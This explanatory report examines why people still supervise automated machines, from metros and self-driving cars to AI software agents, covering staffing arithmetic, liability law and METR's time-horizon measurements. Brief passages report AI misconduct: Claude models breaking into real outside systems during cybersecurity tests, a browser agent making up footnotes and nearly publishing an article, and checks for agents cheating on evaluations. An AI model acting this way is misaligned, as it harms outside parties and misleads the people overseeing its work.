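If a machine needs help twice an hour for 30 seconds each time, one person can serve at most 60 machines. Those 30 seconds must include understanding the situation, which took Bainbridge's operators much longer.

In practice, a supervisor with 60 such machines would fall further and further behind, because requests arrive at random, sometimes several at once. With 30 machines, the supervisor would be busy about half the time, so roughly half of all requests would have to wait. To keep that share below one in ten, the supervisor could have only about six machines. That would still save 83% of the labour, compared with 97% for 30 machines.

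Large fleets can do better by sharing supervisors. If ten people share 300 machines, each still has 30 on average, but a request has to wait only if all ten are busy. Under standard queueing theory, the chance of this is about 4%, assuming that requests are independent and vary randomly in length. A large operator can therefore assign many machines to each supervisor and still answer requests quickly, which is one reason small fleets are harder to run profitably. The advantage disappears when one event affects many machines at once, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

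Sharing a supervisor among several machines doesn't help if a machine needs human help within two seconds. The supervisor would already have to be watching that machine and understand what it was doing, so each supervisor could cover only one. If supervisors also needed regular breaks to stay alert, the company would need more than one person per machine and would spend more on labour than before. For staffing, how long a machine can safely wait for help may therefore matter more than how much of the work it does.

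### When partial automation is good enough

An owner may also keep the attendant because replacing that person isn't worth the money. Bainbridge expected people to remain partly because the value of a product may not justify automating every stage of making it.

Suppose a machine costs $1 million a year to run, including $60,000 for its attendant. Partial automation saves $72,000 a year in fuel and accidents. Full autonomy would save another $8,000 in fuel and accidents, plus 95% of the attendant's wages if each supervisor could look after 20 machines, for a total extra saving of $65,000 a year. If the additional sensors, communications and control room cost $80,000 a year per machine, the owner should stop at partial automation, even though full autonomy works. But if the machine runs around the clock and its attendants cost $300,000 a year, the extra saving is $293,000 and full autonomy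 is clearly worth buying.

This partly explains the difference between metros and taxis. A metro driver costs only pence per passenger, while a taxi driver's wage is a large part of every fare, and partial automation removes none of it.

Partial automation can also provide much of the safety benefit of full autonomy. In European tests that the NTSB cited, a Volvo with the same generation of emergency braking as the Tempe car avoided hitting an adult pedestrian at up to 37 miles per hour. The person drives and the system monitors for danger, which is a better division of work than the one in Tempe. An owner who already has such a system gains less from full autonomy than one who has no automation.

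This stopping point can last for decades, but it isn't permanent. In the example above, the owner would buy the extra equipment if its cost fell from $80,000 to $50,000 a year, or if attendants became much more expensive or impossible to hire.

### Do the people leave, or only move?

David Mindell, an engineer and historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that automation usually moves people and changes their work instead of replacing them. His examples came from deep-sea vehicles, spacecraft, airliners and military drones. A pilot flies a drone from a ground station, often with a second person operating its cameras. Mindell found that any supposedly autonomous machine had people behind it who planned its task, interpreted its results or had written their own judgement into its software. He was sceptical of Google's plan to remove the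 driver from cars.

Mindell's argument is a useful warning against judging automation by whether anyone is in the vehicle. A drone with a full-time pilot on the ground doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed, and Uber's Tempe centre needed far more operators than it had cars. But most of Mindell's examples involve exploration or war, where the people in charge often change the task as they learn more. Driving a taxi or hauling ore requires much less of that kind of judgement.

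Automation can also move people to other roles and still leave far fewer of them. Waymo has 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty, so it needs about 98% fewer assistants than it would need drivers, not counting its cleaners and mechanics. Employment then depends on which remaining jobs grow with the fleet. If Waymo doubles its fleet, it will probably need about twice as many cleaners, but it won't need twice as many software engineers. It will probably also need more assistants, unless its cars need help less often.

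## How much do liability, regulation and labour opposition explain?

Even where one person could safely supervise many machines, the law or a union agreement may require a person at each one. Removing that person can make the manufacturer liable for accidents, require a regulator's approval and break a promise to the workforce. Each of these obstacles affects some machines much more than others.

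### Who pays once the driver has gone

When a driver causes a crash, the driver's insurer usually pays. If nobody was driving, the company that made or operated the car will probably pay. If crashes cost $1,000 per car each year with human drivers and $200 with self-driving software, switching a million cars to the software would cut the total by $800 million a year, but the manufacturer might go from paying almost nothing to paying $200 million a year.

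If manufacturers were liable for crashes, car owners would need less insurance, so the manufacturer could recover the money by charging more for the car. Uncertainty is harder to price, because the manufacturer sells a car once but may have to answer for its software for 15 years, and one fault could cause crashes in thousands of cars. A driverless taxi company earns money on every trip and can take its cars off the road if claims rise, so liability should deter it less.

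A human operator can also absorb blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level and, misled by another reading, the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filters that started the accident.

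Aviation rules can produce the same result. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has still met its standard and the blame falls only on the pilot.

After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, but Uber had also removed safeguards that might have prevented the crash.

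Elish studied how the public and the press assign blame, and did not test whether companies keep operators to take the blame. She also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer was blamed because the technicians could not have seen the fault.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S was approaching a junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road, but he had dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

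In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for an Autopilot crash. The jury awarded about $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

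The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the company's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict, listed the appeal as pending. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability died in committee in March 2026.

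Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misled buyers, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report.

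In the Florida case, a driver was present and mostly at fault, but Tesla still faces $243 million in damages. Having a driver therefore reduces a manufacturer's liability without eliminating it, and boastful advertising may weaken that protection further. But the verdict is under appeal, and one case is weak evidence of what other juries will decide.

### Carmakers that accepted liability

S&P Global (2026) says carmakers prefer advanced Level 2 systems because the manufacturer becomes liable from Level 3 upwards. Mercedes-Benz nevertheless announced in 2022 that it would accept legal responsibility for crashes caused by Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. IMI's *Why Mercedes-Benz is taking responsibility for its Drive Pilot technology* noted that this applied only in Germany, where drivers could look away but had to resume driving when prompted. The pledge also excluded drivers who failed in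 their duty of care, according to Thatcham Research's *COMMENT*, so a dispute could still depend on what the driver was doing.

By February 2026 both Mercedes and BMW had dropped Level 3 from their new models. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Its new Level 2 package costs €1,450 in another model and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they watch the road. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW cited limited customer benefit and weak demand.

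International rules that Germany had adopted now allow Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, so the law did not keep these cars at traffic-jam speeds. Fear of lawsuits may have made the companies cautious about speed, and they would have little reason to say so. But Mercedes had already accepted the liability when it withdrew the product. S&P Global's explanation better fits carmakers that never offered Level 3.

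### How Britain divides responsibility

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* specifies in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. If the vehicle travels with nobody ready to drive, a licensed operator can be made responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

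The UK Parliament gave the "user-in-charge", the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself, immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car prompts the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. But the car must also deal safely with someone who doesn't respond, and the person keeps the immunity if it fails to.

The user can claim immunity by proving that the car was driving itself and that the time to take over had not run out. If the user instead produces evidence that the car mishandled a missed request to take over, prosecutors must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or tampering with the system.

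These rules cover criminal offences. For compensation, an earlier Act, from 2018, requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first and lets the insurer recover the money from the manufacturer. Together, the rules and the Act leave much less room for a moral crumple zone.

The law firm CMS expects the 2024 Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. The part on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). If uncertainty about blame has been the main obstacle for private cars, manufacturers should be unusually keen to sell Level 3 and Level 4 models in Britain once the rest of the Act is in force.

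### Why "equivalent safety" favours the existing arrangement

Regulators usually require a new arrangement to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. For example, Ferraiuolo recorded that the European study of smaller airline crews required flights with one pilot to be as safe as flights with two. Having only one pilot at the controls during cruise has so far failed a similar test.

Under the rule, the result often depends on who has to prove the case. Suppose a company's driverless cars have travelled 50 million miles without a death. At the 2013 US death rate, human drivers would have had a 58% chance of the same record, so the company can't show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. If the law required opponents to show that the cars were more deadly, they would fail too.

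There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the new system, since the existing arrangement has a long record and a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once. But regulators also have a less admirable reason for caution. They may face an inquiry if a car they approved kills someone, because the victim is known, but nobody can identify the people who died because approval came late.

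The choice of comparison also matters. Britain's law commissions considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and being safer than the average driver. Parliament chose "careful and competent", and also required that self-driving vehicles make the roads safer. Drunk and tired drivers pull the average down, so a car exactly as safe as the average driver would fail, although replacing average drivers with it would cause no extra deaths.

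In June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed setting the standard at "careful and competent" driving and no higher. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding one would delay the cars and their expected safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it.

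The proposal avoids part of the statistical problem by assessing behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. Examiners can test these before a car goes on sale, without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A car may still pass and then fail in a rare situation, so the Act lets ministers suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspected problem. If regulators can withdraw approval quickly, they risk less by giving it earlier.

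### Crew laws, union contracts and protected jobs

American railways are the clearest case of workers keeping a job that a machine had made largely unnecessary. Diesel locomotives did not need the fireman who tended the boiler on a steam locomotive, but in 1937 the railways agreed with the unions to keep firemen on most diesels. In 1963, 26 years later, an arbitration board allowed the railways to remove about 90% of the firemen from freight and yard diesels.

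The unions argued that a fireman was also a second lookout and could take over from the engineer. Some states also had laws that required larger crews. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's laws, although a lower court had found that they had no substantial effect on safety. The Court considered the evidence inconclusive and left the judgement to legislators. Crew size is still disputed, and in 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule that generally requires two crew members on a train.

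Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their contract, which runs to 2030, prohibits fully automated equipment. West Coast employers have had the right to automate since a 2008 contract, but by the mid-2020s only three container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had done so on a large scale. West Coast terminals needed the union's consent to automate, but most did not find automation worth buying after the union agreed.

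In the United States, Section 13(c) of the Urban Mass Transportation Act of 1964 requires public transport agencies that take federal grants to protect existing employees against a worsening of their positions. In 1976 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took this to mean that an agency could eliminate train jobs only as the people in them retired or left.

Section 13(c) would delay the savings most in small systems. If an isolated line has 200 drivers and 5% leave each year, about 120 will still be on the payroll after ten years. But if the line belongs to a network with 2,000 drivers, about 100 jobs open up every year, so the agency can move all 200 into other jobs within two years. London has no such law, yet it has not converted its old lines either, so the rule is unlikely to be the main reason that American metros keep their drivers.

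### Same technology, different rules

Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed cars to run with nobody inside and stopped its cities from banning them. Waymo did not open its public service in Austin until 2025, and driverless lorries did not carry freight in Texas until the same year. Florida passed a similar law in 2019, and Waymo opened in Miami in 2026. These services started seven or eight years after the laws passed, so a lack of legal permission does not explain the delay.

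Regulation matters more once the technology works. In January 2026 New York's governor proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because too few legislators supported it. Waymo was by then carrying passengers without drivers in several other states, so the law was an obstacle in New York, at least to launching a first service. Regulation can explain little of the delay before 2020 but a growing part of it since.

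Line 14 of the Paris metro opened without drivers in 1998, while line 1 kept its drivers until 2012, although both lines had the same operator, unions and safety authority. So neither union power nor safety law prevented driverless trains altogether. But a new line displaces no drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of line 1's delay was due to the cost of conversion and how much to workers' resistance.

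The French magazine Capital reported that RATP had an unwritten agreement with its unions to automate no more than one line at a time. The dates are consistent with this, since work on line 4 began in 2016, after line 1 was finished. However, an operator with a limited budget and one experienced team of engineers would also have converted one line at a time. The unions probably influenced the pace and won good terms for the drivers, but financial and engineering limits would have made the conversions slow anyway.

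Mines had driverless trucks years before cities had driverless taxis. Lighter rules on private land may be part of the reason, but driving is also much easier where the public is kept out. Rio Tinto's ore trains are a better test of regulation's effect because they cross public roads and needed a regulator's approval. Software problems delayed them, and the first loaded train ran about two months after approval, so the regulator held them up very little, if at all.

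### When delay was costly, and when caution was right

The best evidence that institutions delayed a change that was already safe comes from the Boeing 737. Union agreements kept a third crew member on some airlines' 737s while other airlines flew the same aircraft with two pilots. The 1981 task force found no safety benefit from a third person in a similar jet. By then, the airlines with three crew members had paid an extra salary on every flight for more than a decade.

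Driverless cars may now be another case. Waymo's own comparison implies that its cars have about 20 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death per 100 million miles than human drivers do. A state that keeps such cars out could therefore have about 20 more of these crashes for every 100 million miles the cars would have driven. This assumes the cars would be as safe in new places and would replace average human driving rather than bus rides or walks.

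Strong evidence also supports caution. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no permit, and one of its cars killed the pedestrian in Tempe 15 months later. A permit might not have prevented the death, since California did not ban test cars with a single operator. But Uber's poor supervision shows why a regulator should not rely on a developer's assurances.

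Cruise is the stronger example because California gave it permits and then had to withdraw them. The FAA let pilots fly certain two-pilot business jets alone for four decades before it found falsified training records. In all these cases, the weakness was partly in the company or its training, and a demonstration of the machine alone would not have revealed that weakness.

### The rules that now apply to software agents

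The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct requirement for a human supervisor. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the management of critical infrastructure. An agent that only writes software would usually fall outside this category.

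Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so one supervisor could in principle oversee many agents. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, however, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that later timetable, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

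The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, which the maker then has to disprove.

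The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It also protects only individuals. A company whose agent sends money to the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit what it can recover.

Insurance may not cover the loss either. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions could apply even if an employee had checked the agent's work. Where insurers use them, businesses must buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves.

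In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it follows the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells its customers.

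Liability of this size gives an employer little reason to keep a person checking the work. If a chatbot made one C$650 mistake in every 10,000 conversations, those mistakes would cost an average of 6.5 cents per conversation, far less than paying someone to read each one. If an agent made mistakes just as often but each cost C$10 million, the average loss would be C$1,000 per task, and a human check would be cheap by comparison.

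## Do AI agents face the same obstacles as vehicles?

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act, for example by running programs, editing files or using a web browser. Like a self-driving car, it can fail in situations its training didn't cover, so an employer may need a person to catch its failures. How much supervision it needs depends on how much harm those failures could do. An agent that writes a program in an isolated copy of a project can do little harm outside that copy, much as a self-driving truck in a closed mine poses little risk to the public. An agent that moves money between real accounts can do more harm.

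### Agents and vehicles compared

| | Car or airliner | Agent writing code with good tests | Agent acting on accounts, patients or live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Possibly death | Usually wasted time | Possibly large and hard to reverse |
| Chance to check and retry | Very little | Good | Varies, as results may appear late |
| Waiting for a person | Difficult on a road, impossible in flight | Easy | Often possible |
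| Copying an improvement | Fast for software, slow for hardware | Fast | Fast, unless someone must approve it |
| New equipment | Vehicles, sensors, sometimes tracks | Little for the user | Connections to other systems |
| Control of the surroundings | High only on closed sites | High | Low |
| Legal barriers | Often high | Few | High in some professions |

An agent can usually stop and wait. If it doesn't know which of two file formats a customer wants, it can ask and work on something else until the customer replies. One person can therefore look after many agents, which is impossible with machines that need help within seconds. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an account of software engineering experiments in early 2026, predicts large benefits from giving an agent about 15 minutes of advice a day. At that rate, one person could advise at most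 32 agents in an eight-hour day.

An agent can also check its work and try again, which a car can't do at a junction. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success on every task, and reliable tests show which attempts worked. Five attempts at each task would raise its success rate to 97%.

Real failures are less random. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in half its attempts at the mixed tasks, allowing five attempts at each task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%.

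When a developer releases a better AI model, customers can switch to it almost at once, as chess players could switch to a stronger program. Driverless taxis and metros spread more slowly because each new car or line needs its own equipment. Fast adoption also spreads faults, so a new version that deletes the wrong files may do so for thousands of customers on the same day.

Agents need little new equipment in the user's office, although their developers need a great deal of computing capacity. Employers may still have to reorganise the work, as AT&T did when it replaced its local telephone operators. For example, a clerk who processes insurance claims may also notice that a form confuses everyone who fills it in. An employer that automates only the processing has to find another way to get the rest of the clerk's work done.

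Control over the surroundings varies most from task to task. A programmer can give an agent a copy of a project and delete the copy if the agent ruins it. Mistakes on the open web are harder to undo. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

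Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Gates physically confine a mine's autonomous trucks, but no working barrier confined these agents to the simulation.

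The law rarely prevents an employer from letting an agent write software, but professional rules may require a licensed person to make a medical decision.

### Why work that is easy to check goes first

According to Redwood Research, software with good tests suits agents for two reasons. The developer can train a model on such work because a computer can mark the answers, and the agent can use the same kind of test while it works. It writes tests, runs its program, fixes whatever failed and repeats this as long as its budget lasts. A bad decision does little harm if a later test exposes it.

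The account describes two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. After someone spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was poor and some features were missing. They did much less on an AI research problem that others had already worked on heavily, making between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress. This came mostly from small adjustments, because the agents were weak at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

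Medical and financial decisions often lack this quick feedback. A lender may not learn for years that a loan was a mistake. A doctor may learn within days that a treatment has failed, but can't undo its effects before trying another. Both jobs also include work that is easy to check, such as matching payments to invoices or comparing a prescription with a list of known drug interactions. Agents could take over this work long before they could make the final decisions alone.

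The saving then depends on how long a person needs to check the result. If a report takes an hour to write and five minutes to check, an agent that writes it saves 92% of the labour. If the checker has to reread all the evidence and needs 50 minutes, it saves 17%, and less once the checker starts correcting mistakes. In the second case, an employer could have an agent do all the writing and still need nearly as many people as before.

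Epoch AI's other two trials, also from February 2026, show how hard it can be to judge output that looks finished. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built a working web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data the researcher supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, the article still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again. One researcher's trials, with 30 to 60 minutes spent on each, can't establish a general failure rate, and newer models would probably do better. But in both cases, a person had to know the subject well to see what was wrong.

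### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used measure of progress in agents is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given probability. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

By 2026 METR was using 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Each agent made six attempts at each task, and a program marked the results. Reviewers also looked for runs in which the agent had cheated.

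METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, α measures the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

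These horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian give 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The uncertainty had also grown, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

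On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

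The update also tested judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR had too few judgement tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

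Horizons also differ between kinds of computer work. Epoch AI cited a finding that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. These shorter horizons were growing at about the same rate as the main figures, which were doubling roughly twice a year at the time. If that continued, agents would reach a given horizon in screen-based work two and a half to three and a half years after reaching it in programming. Driverless vehicles similarly spread from mines and metro lines to city streets.

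### How reliable are the figures?

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human completion times used to calculate it. METR (2026) acknowledged that when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of all 228 tasks had no valid measured time. In the November update, most of the human times for the new tasks were also estimates.

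Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, also questioned what the times mean. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but roughly followed METR's assumption elsewhere. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

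Their criticism affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part, since the best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date when agents reach a given horizon by only about four months.

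The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, which is a greater problem for employers. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark. Its contractors also don't know the project when they start a task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced colleague. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

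It is also unclear how far success on tasks carries over to large projects. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, from Second Thoughts, compares the program that became Google Docs, which took about one person-year, with a later log-analysis system that took about 100. Its writer helped build both. The second project depended on skills the first had hardly used, such as seeing a pattern in a month of faults and finding one change that would prevent them all. Engineers also used what they learned from each piece of work to change how they did the next, which an agent can't do if it forgets everything when it finishes its part.

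Cotra, who now works at METR, expects task size to matter less. A one-hour bug fix is almost impossible to divide among several people, but teams routinely divide projects that take months or years. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could plan larger projects and others carry out the parts, with far more detailed records than people would tolerate keeping. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might take two months. The disagreement is partly about how much of a team's knowledge its members can write down.

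### From 50% to 99.9%

Few employers would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because measuring those would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Estimates of horizons at higher reliability therefore depend on a model of how agents fail.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes. Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

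success = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 24 hours, the agent completes half of its 24-hour tasks and a quarter of its 48-hour tasks. The formula also gives the maximum task length for a higher success rate.

| Success rate | Longest task in Ord's model | Longest task on a METR-style curve fitted to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 5 minutes |
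| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 18 seconds |

In Ord's model, each further nine of reliability makes the longest suitable task about ten times shorter. Before agents can handle tasks of the original length at the higher reliability, their time horizon has to double about 3.3 times, which would take about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. For comparison, Andrej Karpathy's recollection of Tesla's self-driving software implies one nine every 20 to 30 months.

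Ord's formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.36, which is close to the prediction. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo, or 0.18 times its 50% horizon. The first published estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.07, although METR soon corrected a mistake in its fitting. For these newer models, the formula makes high reliability look closer than it is.

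The last column of the table assumes that GPT-5's ratio holds. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80%, which moves the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, required tasks about 5.5 times shorter. On METR's type of curve, every further fourfold rise in the odds requires tasks to be shorter by the same factor. Each nine then takes about 4.1 doublings, or nearly 15 months. The figures for 99% and 99.9% lie far outside the range that METR measured, so they mainly show how much the results depend on the choice of curve.

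Ord has since changed his view, concluding in 2026 that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao showed that horizon data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. Its chance of success halves with every extra hour of task length on one kind, and with every extra ten hours on the other. Averaged over both kinds, its success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 56% on two-hour tasks, a relative fall of 22%. Between 10 and 11 hours the relative fall is only 7%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind. The agent seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, although its hourly failure rate on each kind stays constant.

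If an agent's failures are random, only a better model or more checking will help an employer. If they are concentrated in certain kinds of task, the employer can keep those for people and let agents do the rest alone, just as Waymo chooses which streets its cars drive on. GPT-5 got a third of the tasks right every time and a third wrong every time, which suggests that much of the failure is concentrated in certain kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian also found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. But the employer has to recognise the hard tasks before the agent starts, and people are often surprised by which tasks are hard for agents.

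Long tasks may also be harder from the start. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao gave each model a problem and a version of it with twice as many steps. Accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, was lower every time in the longer version. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of information in the prompt. The problems were artificial, and larger commercial models may behave differently, but the result suggests that an employer can't calculate an agent's reliability on a long job from its reliability on short ones.

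### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies are the most likely place to find agents that work without people. They have the newest models and staff who know how to use them, and much of their work is programming.

Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did, which would make the agents' share 75%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the report behind the story, described an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a model.

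A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents succeed at delegated research tasks. They completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours on real work. METR found a horizon of a working week, which is about 16 times as long.

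Similarly, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The 88% doesn't measure how much human labour remained, because a change that needs two minutes of a person's time counts as much as one that needs a day.

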